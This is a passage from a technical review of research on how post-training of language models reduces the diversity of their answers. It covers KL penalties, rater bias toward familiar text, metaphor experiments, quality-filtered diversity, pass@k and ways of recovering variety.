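GX-Chen and colleagues derive a correction from the ratio formula. They choose the most probable good answer as an anchor and give every other good answer a bonus of β × ln(anchor's old probability / that answer's old probability). For B, at β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, which is just enough to make B as probable as A. With this change, the model learned in many runs of the integer task to give 1 and 2 about equally often while still using the right format.

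The same study found less narrowing on open-ended requests. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted distinct answers on a set of creative prompts. The count was 4.01 before RL and 3.88 or 3.96 after two ordinary RL methods, each with a standard error of about 0.25. With the correction, it was 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of penalty. Ordinary RL therefore caused no clear loss on this measure, though the starting model had already been post-trained and may have had less variety to lose. However, a diversity measure based on similarity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, and the correction did not prevent the drop.

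### Disagreement about the penalty

Other researchers blame the direction of the KL penalty. Machine learning textbooks often associate reverse KL, KL(new, old), with concentrating on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL, KL(old, new), with covering all its peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to reverse KL and proposes an approximation to forward KL instead.

GX-Chen and colleagues answer that this rule of thumb holds when a model is too simple to match its target. A bell curve can't fit two separate peaks, so it must fit one or stretch over both. A language model can represent many peaks, so the shape of the target matters most. Using forward KL as the penalty gives a different optimum, β × old probability / (Λ − reward), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep the same ratio of probabilities as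 in the old model.

The direction of the penalty does affect how quickly variety disappears. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the forward penalty gives the better one a probability of 70.7% at β = 0.1, 91.0% at β = 0.02 and 99.5% at β = 0.001. At that last value, the weaker answer would still appear about once in 200 draws, whereas under the usual penalty it would never appear in practice.

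A language model also cannot always reach its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 or 1 when the model cannot represent the ideal solution, which drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. With a small β, the best the model can do may be to concentrate on a few reliably correct answers. This would cause a collapse even where GX-Chen and colleagues' formula predicts none.

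*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse. An exponential is never zero, so every answer the old model could give keeps some probability. That is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but a user who samples ten answers won't notice the difference between zero and one in 10^43.

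### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that training favours one of several equally good answers because the people who rate the answers are biased. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and often take it to be more accurate. If raters do the same with text, they will prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers.

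A base model's probability for a text is a reasonable measure of how conventional it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln(old probability)

leaving out a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The number α measures how much raters favour familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum multiplies each old probability by exp((α/β) × ln(old probability)), which is the old probability raised to the power α/β. Together with the old probability already in the formula, this gives

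new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. An exponent above 1 has the same effect on these answers as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + α/β). Suppose a base model gives 7 a probability of 15% and each of the other ten integers 8.5%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5, and the probability of 7 rises to 63%.

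To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the largest Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In all 28,283 pairs, with a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

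Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often the preferred answer was the more probable one under each of five base models. The shares ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest is within sampling error of 50%, but most are well above it. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the answers, and the shares were 57.5% to 60.2%. Models acting as raters may therefore also favour more probable answers. This matters for Tülu 3 because GPT-4o rated its answers.

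This evidence shows that preferred answers tend to be more probable, but it is less clear that raters prefer them because they are familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and more probable. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect quality rather than familiarity. The comparison across four datasets does not control for quality.

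The estimate also doesn't establish how strong the effect on a trained model would be. Zhang and colleagues averaged the log probability over the tokens of each answer, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a single-token answer the two are the same, and an α of 0.57 with a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the exponent is only 1.06. The bias could therefore severely sharpen the distribution over short answers but have hardly any effect on long ones unless β is very small.

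Raising probabilities to a power changes the gaps between them but not their order, so among equally good answers, a base model's most likely answer should remain the most likely after post-training. That held for 7 among the integers from 0 to 10, but not in Ansari's longer range, where the most likely answer from the 8B Llama 3.1 changed. A preference for familiar text may contribute to the narrowing, but something else must have caused that change.

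### Are the favourites new?

Post-training might create a model's favourite answers or bring out ones the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the favourites come from pretraining.

Each of four models answered the 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat that Jiang and colleagues had used, giving 50 answers per request at every post-training stage. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request.

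| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers are already very similar after SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards. The requests that drew the most uniform answers after SFT continued to do so later, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between successive stages.

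This reading is convincing for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3, where DPO added another 0.09 to 0.10. Schaeffer and colleagues' median for different ideas in response to the same request was 0.70 to 0.72. If the two studies' measurements are comparable, the 8B Tülu model was no more repetitive than that after SFT, and most of the narrowing happened during DPO. The table has no column for the base models, which can't answer these requests without special prompts, so it doesn't show how much changed during SFT.

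### Planting metaphors in the training data

To test what SFT can do, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B Llama 3.1 base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small dataset of instructions and answers that contains no metaphors. They added 30 metaphors to teach the format, avoiding the five topics they planned to test and the images they expected to see. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time, although no training example had used that metaphor.

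Next they added one metaphor per topic. When this was already the model's most common metaphor, it rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, but the sixth most common appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt any of the food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich.

Those results come from training a small set of added parameters. Fortier and colleagues repeated the main comparison while training the whole network. The table gives the percentage of answers that used the favourite image.

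| Topic | Favourite image | No metaphor added | Favourite added | Food metaphor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River | 57 | 90 | 39 |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79 | 75 | 32 |
| Doubt | Shadow | 20 | 39 | 16 |
| Language | Map | 31 | 59 | 18 |
| Hope | Seed | 30 | 60 | 26 |

The model never used the food image it had been shown. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a favourite but not introduce one, and that more varied training examples might therefore not help much.

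The results in the last column suggest that an unusual example may weaken a favourite without replacing it. Adding an odd metaphor lowered the favourite's share in all five topics, by 47 percentage points for nostalgia and 18 for time. With 100 answers per cell, those two drops are too large to be chance, though the smaller ones could be. The two large drops could still come from differences between training runs. With the first training method, the favourite's average share fell less, from 39% to 32%.

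With enough repetition, the model also adopted the sandwich image. This took five to seven copies in the training data, while a single copy was enough to strengthen the river image. The selected models had passed over the data 14 times, so five to seven copies amount to 70 to 98 exposures, though they still make up less than 1% of the examples. SFT can therefore introduce a new favourite image unless examples of it are rare. A full-scale dataset with hundreds of thousands of answers from one teacher could easily repeat that teacher's favourite images more than seven times.

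Sampling settings also account for part of the concentration. The favourites averaged 39% of answers with the usual truncation at 0.9, but 30% without truncation and 28% at a temperature of 1.2. The favourite images hardly changed across these settings.

### Favourites in base models

Fortier and colleagues then looked directly for the favourites in three base models. The plainest prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and let the model complete it. A second prompt listed three well-known metaphors first. A third put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the plain prompt to make the text read like the start of a chatbot's reply.

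The plain prompt gave varied completions. The chatbot opening gave the most uniform ones, although it contained no instruction and the models had received no post-training. The table shows each model's most common image with that opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
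| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The 87% for Llama 3.1 shows that a base model can be as repetitive as an aligned one when the text suggests that an assistant is speaking. Time is the extreme case, however, and on the other four topics the most common image usually appeared in a third of the answers or less. Some of the contrast with the plain prompt may also come from the measurement, because completions of that prompt often did not follow the expected format and the extraction program could not always identify their images.

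A base model's most common answer also depends on what comes before the request. After three common metaphors, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 82% of its completions. After three less conventional ones, that fell to 27%, and 71% used neither the river nor the thief. So the base model can produce several distributions of answers, some narrow and some broad, depending on the context. SFT may narrow the answers largely by making the model always respond as if it were in the assistant's context.

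Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuning changed most of the base Llama's top images in the chatbot setting. The top image for nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph, for language from a bridge to a map, and for hope from a light to a compass. Only the river and the shadow stayed the same. For the three topics that changed, post-training seems to have selected among images that were already plausible under the base model, so it is too simple to say that it either "revealed" or "created" the new ones.

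The origin of a base model's favourite is also unclear. Recent pretraining text probably includes answers written by chatbots, and a model trained on them could predict a river after a chatbot's opening because earlier chatbots wrote about rivers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such exposure may explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting to become repetitive. They did not examine the pretraining data in detail, but a preliminary check indicated that an image's frequency in the data does not by itself predict the favourites.

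The evidence is also limited to metaphors on five topics, and only one base model received the experimental fine-tuning. The training set had about 1,000 examples, while Tülu 3's was nearly a thousand times larger. Fortier and colleagues changed individual examples in the set, not its overall make-up.

Prompts may also affect random numbers differently from metaphors. Solved examples made the base models' metaphors more uniform, but the 8B Llama 3.1 base model still spread its integers fairly evenly when Ansari put solved examples before his requests. A chatbot's opening line might still skew the numbers. If it did, the aligned models' preference for 7 would come at least partly from what the base model had already learned about how assistants answer. If the numbers stayed even, post-training would have had to produce most of the skew.

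## Variety among good answers: quality filters and repeated sampling

A base model's answers may vary because it produces many different good answers, or because many of its answers are wrong, irrelevant or unreadable. Most measures of output diversity don't distinguish between these cases. A scrambled answer resembles no other answer, so it raises the count of distinct answers and lowers their average similarity. Base models produce more such answers than aligned models do. Some of the drop in diversity scores after post-training could therefore come from removing bad answers, without the loss of any good ones.

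Quality-filtered diversity avoids this problem by counting only answers that are correct or good enough. Suppose two models are each asked 20 times to name a European capital. Model A gives 20 different answers, but only five are capitals, and the rest are other cities, countries or fragments of text. Model B gives eight different answers, seven of them capitals and one a wrong answer that appears once. Model A leads by 20 to 8 if every different answer counts, but Model B leads by 7 to 5 if only correct ones do.

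Another way to use the filter is to compare only the valid answers with each other. A's five valid answers are all different, while B's 19 contain many repeats, so A is more varied by this measure. Someone who can ask only 20 times still gets more from B. But A would need about 76 more or less random tries to produce 19 capitals, and by then it might have named more than seven different ones. The count per try measures how useful a model is, but the comparison among valid answers is better evidence of whether post-training has narrowed its range.

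### Several views in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that aligned models appear less diverse largely because they leave out poor content and gather several views into one longer answer. They compared the 7B Llama 2 base model with its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat. Each model gave five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 broader questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is.

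The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Model | Similarity between answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Controversial | Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 |
| Broad | Base | 0.11 | 3.08 |
| Broad | Chat | 0.34 | 4.94 |

Chat's answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the broad ones. To check whether Chat had lost useful information, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 how fully a Chat answer covered the content of each base answer. The base answers with the most information missing from Chat's tended to be unhelpful, and Chat usually covered the content of the helpful ones.

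On the controversial questions, most base answers took one side, while most Chat answers presented both. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different answers, to Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out a range of views. Overton pluralism is more useful to a person who asks only once. Dhingra draws the same distinction and notes that current models tend to trade variety across answers for several views within each one.

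This explanation works only where an answer has room for several views. A model can't combine them when the user wants one metaphor or one number. Length also doesn't explain all the repetition in this study. GPT-3.5's answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as Chat's but even more similar to each other, at 0.45.

The evidence that nothing useful was lost also depends on how GPT-4 rates helpfulness. If it favors the thorough, balanced style of an aligned model, it may give a lower score to a base model's answer that contains an unusual but worthwhile idea. Also, five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 mostly show what the base model is most likely to write, so the comparison would seldom include rarer good ideas.

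Lake and colleagues then tested the reverse possibility, that the aligned model produces answers the base model can't. They gave the base model solved examples and a summary of Chat's answer to the same question. On the broad questions, the closest of five base answers had an average similarity of 0.33 to Chat's answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two Chat answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour but doesn't extend it. However, because the summary supplied the content, the test shows only that the base model can express such an answer, not that it would have chosen the same content.

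### Programs and stories

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured what they call effective semantic diversity using programs, because a computer can check a program without relying on another language model's judgement. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the goal of each, leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function. The model could then write any function that accepted the input.

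A program was valid if it ran without error and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all the test inputs, even if their code differed. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. In a second experiment, models wrote stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and similarity.

The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and included all ten that West and Potts tested. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.8 is usually considered large. "Preference-tuned" covers models trained with DPO, RL or both, and a positive number means these models were more diverse.

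| Comparison | Task | Without a quality filter | With a quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and preference-tuned | Programs | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Base and preference-tuned | Stories | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| SFT and preference-tuned | Programs | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| SFT and preference-tuned | Stories | −2.39 | +1.54 |

The filter reverses the result in all four rows. But when Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, so post-training had still narrowed the range of good answers. The preference-tuned models scored higher because they wrote more valid programs, as with model B and its capitals.

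The scoring formulas may exaggerate the advantage. Shypula and colleagues use a pairwise score for programs, and the formula as printed counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. Suppose one model writes 20 valid programs out of 32 that all do the same thing, and another writes only three valid programs out of 32, all different. The first model scores 0.48 and the second 0.18, although the second wrote more distinct valid programs.

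The formula for stories avoids this error, but it multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each, so the score can rise even when variety falls. If the quality of both stories rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while the difference halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.13 to 0.32. The bar for programs is also low, since a function that just returns its input would pass. These results are good evidence that preference-tuned models give a user more usable material per try, but weak evidence that they keep the base model's range.

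The filter also changes the effect of model size. In NoveltyBench, larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers. Larger models scored slightly higher than smaller ones from the same family on Shypula and colleagues' filtered score, with effects of 0.26 for programs and 0.53 for stories. The higher quality of the larger models' answers could explain the difference, because NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers ignores quality.

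### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost at each stage of post-training, then estimated how much of that loss came from removing errors. They tested 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Each version generated 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The main measure of diversity was the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt.

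All 13 versions come from one base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lineages go through SFT, DPO and then RL, while the six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL. For the Think models, the researchers measured only the final answers. The table shows the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

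| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct lineage started from the Think model after SFT, not directly from the base model, and at that point had 38% of the base model's diversity. A second round of SFT, on answers from a broader mix of sources, raised this to 62%, so further post-training can restore some of the variety that earlier post-training removed. DPO then removed most of that gain.

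The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity, but most also improved much less. On the GSM8K math problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. These results therefore don't show that RL can match the full recipe's gains without narrowing a model's answers.

Wording can become more varied even as content becomes more similar. For stories, a score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the average cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so the loss of variety in content came with a large gain in judged quality.

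Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, to test whether the reasoning was making the final answers alike. They report that this didn't restore diversity on any task, which their results support for most tasks but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the finished Think model's average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The news summaries also became much worse. GPT-4.1 mini preferred them to the reference summaries in 49.6% of comparisons, down from 97.8%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore come from poor answers.

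### Removed errors and real narrowing

For six tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance among all 16 answers to these tasks, then among only the correct ones. If diversity falls only because errors disappear, the second distance should stay the same. On GSM8K, from the base model to the finished Think model, the distance fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones. By this measure, about 70% of the lost diversity came from correct answers becoming more alike.

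The shares Karouzos and colleagues give in their text are mostly lower. The table compares them with the results of applying the same calculation to the average distances they report for the finished models.

| Task | Share of real narrowing stated in the text | Think, from averages | Instruct, from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 83.4% | 95% | 91% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 57–64% | 70% | 65% |
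| MATH, algebra | 57–64% | 71% | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 57–64% | 71% | 60% |
| MBPP, programming | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| HumanEval, programming | under 10% | – | 10% |

The stated figures may come from averaging over more models or combining the problems differently. The difference matters most for MBPP, where real narrowing accounts for less than half of the loss in one calculation and more than half in the other. In both calculations, real narrowing accounts for most of the loss on IFEval and mathematics and almost none of it on HumanEval.

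The HumanEval result is the least reliable, because the base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 tries. Measuring the distance between correct answers takes at least two of them, so the base model's average covers at most 23 of the 164 problems, while the aligned models' averages cover nearly all 164. The same mismatch exists on the other tasks but is smaller. If the base model's correct answers come mostly from easy problems with one obvious solution, its average understates the variety it would show on harder problems, and the real narrowing is greater than the calculation suggests.

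On most of these tasks, even the base model's correct answers varied little. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all are identical and 16 if all are unrelated. Among correct answers, it was about 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models, with higher values on IFEval. Diversity fell more on tasks where no program can identify the good answers. On a set of questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Separating the errors from the legitimate views in that loss requires first deciding which views are legitimate.

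### Tasks with nothing to filter

A quality filter has nothing to remove when a model picks random integers from 0 to 10. If a model answers 7 in 95% of 1,500 draws and splits the rest evenly among the other ten integers, each of those should still appear about seven or eight times. All eleven integers will almost certainly appear, so the model gets the same score on a count of distinct valid answers as one that draws evenly.

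Quality filters can't select for a mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors either, because all three moves are legal and none is better than the others against an opponent who plays each equally often. Dhingra describes a similar problem in how models portray people, where each portrait may be acceptable by itself but some groups rarely appear across many portraits.

Removing bad answers therefore can't explain why aligned models did worse at random numbers and games. West and Potts had already discarded invalid numbers, and the aligned models' numbers were still more uneven than the base models'. A quality filter could affect their poetry result, however. The base model won all four contests for originality, but its poems ranked lowest for overall preference. If a poem had to be reasonably pleasant to qualify, some of the winning poems might be excluded.

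### Many tries at the same problem

Variety can also help on single-answer tasks if the model may try more than once. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers contains at least one correct one:

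pass@k for one problem = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong.

A model that scores much lower than another on one try can score higher when both get many tries. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each try, while its trained version has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. The base model scores 10% on one try, and the trained version scores 54%. The base model is ahead from nine tries on. It solves nearly every problem with 100 tries, while the trained version stays at 60%.

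The Olmo 3 results show part of this pattern. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with one try and with 16 tries.

| Test | Base, 1 try | Base, 16 tries | Think, 1 try | Think, 16 tries | Instruct, 1 try | Instruct, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 50.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 81.2 |
| MBPP | 23.9 | 54.0 | 44.1 | 58.0 | 37.8 | 53.2 |
| HumanEval | 1.6 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 98.2 |

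On MBPP, the base model trailed Instruct by 14 points on one try but was level with it after 16 tries. With more tries, Instruct also overtook Think on MATH algebra and HumanEval. The base model stayed far behind on HumanEval, although it did much better on MBPP, which also consists of short programming problems. It may not have followed the format that HumanEval requires.

Pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program. Majority voting doesn't need a checker. The model answers several times, and the most common final answer becomes its response. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but it raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

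These gains of 24 points and 0.4 points aren't directly comparable, because Think could have gained no more than 7 points. But voting also removed a much larger share of the base model's errors than of Think's, about 55% versus 6%. The base model with 16 votes still scored well below Think with a single answer, so its greater variety didn't make it the better choice for these problems.

Comparing models with equal accuracy removes the difference in starting points. On MATH algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model without its written reasoning both got about 49% right on one try. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also about twice as varied as the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that this kind of diversity determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling.

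That conclusion is too strong for voting, which counts only final answers. Two correct solutions to the same problem end in the same number, so differences between them don't affect the vote. The gain from voting depends on how a model's successes and errors are spread across problems and tries. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, voting doesn't help. If it instead solves every problem on half its tries, and makes a different mistake each time it fails, it would get nearly all of them right with voting. Varied correct solutions may often accompany this second pattern without causing it.

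Voting can also make results worse. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think's from 8.6% to 6.9%. When a model's most common answer is a misconception, voting selects it more reliably.

### When the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k with many more than 16 tries. They asked whether RL with an automatic check teaches a model to solve new problems, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained with RL directly from the base model. All the models got the same prompt, without solved examples.

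In every comparison, the RL-trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. But most of those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models, so they isolate the effect of RL but not of post-training as a whole.

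The gap appeared gradually during training. In one run, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 left first-try results about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

In theory, RL with a penalty should raise pass@k for every k, because at the optimum correct answers are more probable on every problem where the old model had any chance of success. This decline must come from how training works in practice, where the model learns from few samples and the same parameters affect its answers to every problem.

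Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its tries. It then has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. But Yue and colleagues drew only eight answers per problem at each training step, and all eight will be wrong 92% of the time. Training on this problem therefore usually has no correct answer to reinforce, while updates from easier problems can make the model less likely to solve it.

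A model's pass@256 can fall without the model completely losing an ability. If its chance of solving a problem on each try drops from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries drops from 92% to 23%. The trained model can still find the solution, but a 256-try test will usually record the problem as unsolved.

Yue and colleagues also examined whether the trained model's solutions were new. For two problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, they calculated how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the ones the base model tended to write. This suggests RL had mostly made existing solutions more common, though two problems are a small sample.

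By contrast, a 7B Qwen model trained on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model, whether given few or many tries per problem. Post-training can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves if it supplies solutions the model wouldn't have found itself.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection to these results is that a model with hundreds of tries can reach the right number by chance. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999. A program that guessed evenly among them would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries, and a 12% chance in 128 tries. A more varied model guesses a wider range of numbers, so this could favour the base model.

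Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore inflated both models' scores somewhat but doesn't seem to explain the base model's lead. The AIME sample is too small to settle the point for the hardest problems. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

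The effect of longer training is a more serious uncertainty. Pass@256 declined during the run, which suggests that simply continuing it wouldn't have helped. But Yue and colleagues found that pass@k improved slightly when they sampled 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, and they leave open whether a model trained on a much larger scale could eventually overtake the base model.

The Olmo 3 results include two RL-Zero models that trained for more steps, with mixed results. On HumanEval, the base model solved 14.0% of problems in 16 tries, the ordinary RL-Zero coding model 26.8% and the longer-trained one 89.6%. On MBPP, the three scores were 54.0%, 53.2% and 53.2%. If the extra training had greatly improved the model's programming, its MBPP score should have risen too. The model may instead have learned the format that HumanEval requires. Sixteen tries are also too few to show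 what happens at 256 tries.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL often improves first-try results without increasing the number of problems solved when the model gets many tries (large k). It attributes this to the lack of reward from problems the model never solves, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. To get past this limit, the paper proposes a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. By its standard, the curriculum succeeds if the trained model can solve problems that the base model fails to solve in the same large number of tries.

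## Recovering variety from aligned models

If a different prompt makes an aligned model's answers varied again, post-training can't have destroyed its ability to vary them, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The usual test understated that ability. Retraining the model or combining it with its base version gives weaker evidence about the aligned model, because the variety may come from the new training or the base model. Any of these methods can still show that varied answers and high benchmark scores are compatible, provided accuracy holds while the method is in use.

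### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to recover variety is to raise the temperature, but this often fails when the model has to make a single choice. A higher temperature makes bad alternatives more likely along with good ones, so West and Potts's aligned models still chose some numbers more often than others after the researchers matched their entropy to the base model's. Some distributions are also too sharp for any available temperature setting to correct.

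The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to include a bad word. If each of an answer's 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a word that ruins it, about 18% of answers will contain such a word. If a higher temperature raises the chance to 1%, about 87% will. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, found a similar pattern in translations and summaries by two families of models with about 7 billion parameters. Quality stayed fairly stable up to a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply above it. They also cite earlier findings that temperature mainly varies the wording of answers and has little effect on their content.

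Raising the temperature can be worthwhile when it is below 1.0. In *String Seed of Thought*, DeepSeek-R1 gave eight answers to each of NoveltyBench's handwritten requests. On average, 4.70 of the eight were distinct at the model's recommended temperature of 0.6, and 5.57 were distinct at 1.0. A score that also counts quality rose from 5.17 to 6.03.

### Removing the chat template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether the chat template itself makes a model's answers less varied. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions both inside the usual template and as plain text. The nine tasks included answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books. Plain text produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of stories, the average cosine distance between the 8B Llama 3 model's answers was 0.19 with the template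 and 0.38 with plain text.

The exact markers in the template mattered less than whether the prompt looked like a conversation. Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones in one test and kept only plain labels for the user and the assistant in another. Both formats produced less variety than plain text. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's opening line can make even a base model's answers less varied.

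Asking for creativity within the template recovered far less variety than using plain text. For a small Llama model, the request raised the average distance between stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, while plain text raised it to 0.48. The request also lowered the entropy of the model's book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

So the aligned models could still give more varied answers than they do in a chat. To see how gaining this variety affects performance, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B Llama 3.2 base model on Tülu 3's SFT data, once with a chat template and once without. The table shows the average cosine distance over the six tasks that used this measure, and scores on four benchmarks. MMLU is an older, easier version of MMLU-Pro.

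| Format in training | Format in testing | Distance | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Chat template | 0.42 | 39.4 | 30.9 | 48.7 | 16.5 |
| Chat template | Plain text | 0.52 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 48.8 | 30.5 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 0.51 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 51.0 | 12.8 |

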